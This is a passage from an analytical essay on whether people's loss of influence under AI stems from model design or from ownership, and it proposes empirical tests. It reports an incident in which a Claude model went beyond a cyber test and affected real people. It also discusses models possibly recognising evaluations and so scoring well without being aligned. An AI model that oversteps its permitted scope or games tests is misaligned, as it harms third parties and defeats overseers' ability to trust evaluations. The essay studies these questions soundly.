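Comparing whole countries adds another difficulty. In Wossnig's simulation, a state stayed solvent if it taxed enough, regardless of who owned the capital. Two countries with very different ownership could have equally healthy budgets, so a researcher who looked only at their finances would miss any difference in who made the decisions. Wossnig also finds that countries that own AI need almost the opposite policies from countries that import it. Differences between the United States and Norway might therefore have more to do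 with who sells AI than with who owns shares.

The fourth and sixth tests are the most telling at present, because companies are changing their models and choosing among remedies now.

### Whether influence recovers as AI becomes more faithful

AI companies replace their models every few months, while the companies' owners stay much the same. This makes the fourth test something like an experiment that varies design while holding ownership constant. If people regained influence as models became more faithful, that would strongly support the technical account.

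Running the test requires knowing whether the models have become more faithful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to establish this. One section argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, based on eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

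Between its two reports of 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. That is the wrong direction for the test, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the models became less faithful, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same faults. The rating combines faithfulness with capability, and the test requires separating them.

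METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

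For the fourth test, the reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, its good record is little evidence of whether a more capable successor would be faithful. Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited evidence, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

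More access has not solved the problem. METR had already reviewed a different section, on AI that automates research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

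The public could check less of the reasoning this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders can therefore read in full a review based on little access, or read one based on much more access without seeing most of its best evidence.

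Even good behaviour in tests can be hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better when tested, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they detect that they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

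If better training explains the models' higher test scores, they should also behave better in deployment. If the models merely recognize tests, scores could improve every year while behaviour in deployment stayed the same. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

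The economist in the earlier example can put a price on this doubt. She had trusted the tests completely. Suppose she now thinks there is an even chance that they measured nothing. If they measured nothing, she should expect people to keep losing influence with a probability of 60 percent under the technical account as well, because its remedy never arrived. Her probability for the observation under the technical account rises from 15 percent to

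0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.375,

and her confidence in the political-economic account falls from 80 percent to 62. The uncertainty works in both directions. If people's influence recovered while test scores rose, she couldn't be sure that the models deserved the credit.

Cotra thinks companies' claims about safety are too vague to confirm or refute, so she wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their verdicts. This would help with the fourth test, because other researchers could decide for themselves whether a new model was more faithful.

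A narrower version of the test would not need access to a laboratory, because anyone with an account can check whether a company's assistant gives customers accurate directions for cancelling a subscription or making a complaint. Researchers could check a few hundred companies every month and see whether more customers left or won their complaints after the assistants improved. If they did, faithful design would have restored a little of customers' influence. If companies responded to the improved assistants by making cancellation harder in some other way, that would favour the political-economic account. Such a study would cover only small matters, and people's influence over a bank may not follow the same pattern as their influence over a government.

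### Whether firms adopt cheap remedies voluntarily

The sixth test depends on what "cheap" means. Both accounts predict that a company will adopt a remedy that costs $1 million and brings in $3 million of new business. Both also predict that it will refuse one that costs $1 million to install and $100 million in lost sales, since an alignment tax can be too high even on the technical account. The accounts disagree about remedies that cost almost no money but give somebody else a say, such as hiring software that shows rejected applicants the reasons for a decision and lets a union inspect the records. The technical account predicts that firms will use such software once it works, while the political-economic account predicts that managers will find reasons not to.

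Most recent examples of restraint involve faulty models that could harm a firm's own customers. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. Like OpenAI's decision to shelve a model, these slowdowns show that firms will hold back their own work for the sake of better design in such cases.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei lists steps that he says were commercially costly, including strict filters against help with biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model, support for a Californian AI safety law called SB 53, and a refusal to sell to companies in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps had a substantial cost, but he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several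 of them.

Calvin's list favours institutional remedies. It includes the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defends both as necessary for flexibility. He concedes that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's other examples better, such as a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfigured test for incidents in which Claude had hacked people.

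The biological filters are the best evidence here for the technical account, because they are a design remedy and Anthropic makes them stricter than sales alone would require. But Anthropic's owners would suffer from a pandemic like everyone else, and neither the filters nor the delay to Mythos gives workers or users any new power over the company. A company that served only its owners' long-term interests might therefore have taken both steps.

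Anthropic could soon provide a better example by training its preference model to penalize disempowering answers like those researchers found in conversations with Claude. The engineering would probably be cheap for a company of its size, but the change might make the product slightly less popular, because users tended to like those conversations. If Anthropic and its competitors made the change anyway, without pressure from a regulator, that would be evidence against the view that owners keep only the designs that profit them. If they all declined, it could still be because the method didn't work well in practice.

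Fear of regulation makes it hard to tell what a firm has done voluntarily. A company may add a feature because it expects a law to require it, or because it hopes to persuade legislators that no law is necessary. The EU AI Act's rule that people must be able to override many hiring and management systems does not apply until December 2027. Researchers could check how many European employers install a working override before then, and how many employers elsewhere do so in countries where no such law is coming.

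If most employers gave workers an override early and everywhere, the design alone would have been enough. A sudden rise in adoption in Europe just before the legal deadline would favour the institutional remedy. Adoption elsewhere after the deadline will be less informative, because software companies may sell the European version worldwide to avoid maintaining two products, which would give American workers an override that neither their employers wanted nor their government required.

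### Results that would favour neither account

Suppose the research institute's experiments with the clinics find that nurses lost the same amount of influence under every owner and with every model. Both accounts would then have failed, and competition or substitution would be the likelier cause. The institute could distinguish them by studying organizations without rivals.

A city's water company is a good test case, since its customers cannot go elsewhere. If its engineers keep their influence while those in competitive industries lose theirs, competition is probably responsible. If they lose influence just as fast, even though the company is publicly owned and its AI follows instructions, the substitution of AI for people explains the result better. A strict budget could put similar pressure on a public company, so the comparison would work best with one that has money to spare.

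Competition should also affect what firms ask governments to do. A company trapped by competition would refuse to hold back alone but welcome a rule that also bound its rivals. Anthropic's behaviour partly fits this. It dropped its unilateral commitments, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. Cotra likewise expects that individual restraint will not be enough and that the industry will probably need internationally enforced shared standards.

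But a company that only wanted to protect its profits might also ask for a law, if the law was weak and prevented stricter ones. Calvin objects that a bill Anthropic drafted for Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others. The contents of the laws a company supports are therefore better evidence than its general enthusiasm for regulation. It would be hard to explain by the owners' interests alone if Anthropic backed a binding limit that cost it as much as it cost its rivals.

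Substitution more directly predicts that people's influence depends on whether their organization could still run on its staff alone, without AI. A city could find out which of its offices can do this by switching off its AI for one day a year and letting staff do the work. If the offices that coped well were also the ones where staff could still win an argument with management, regardless of who owned the system or how well it was designed, substitution would have a strong claim to be the main cause. The drill would also give staff practice at working without AI.
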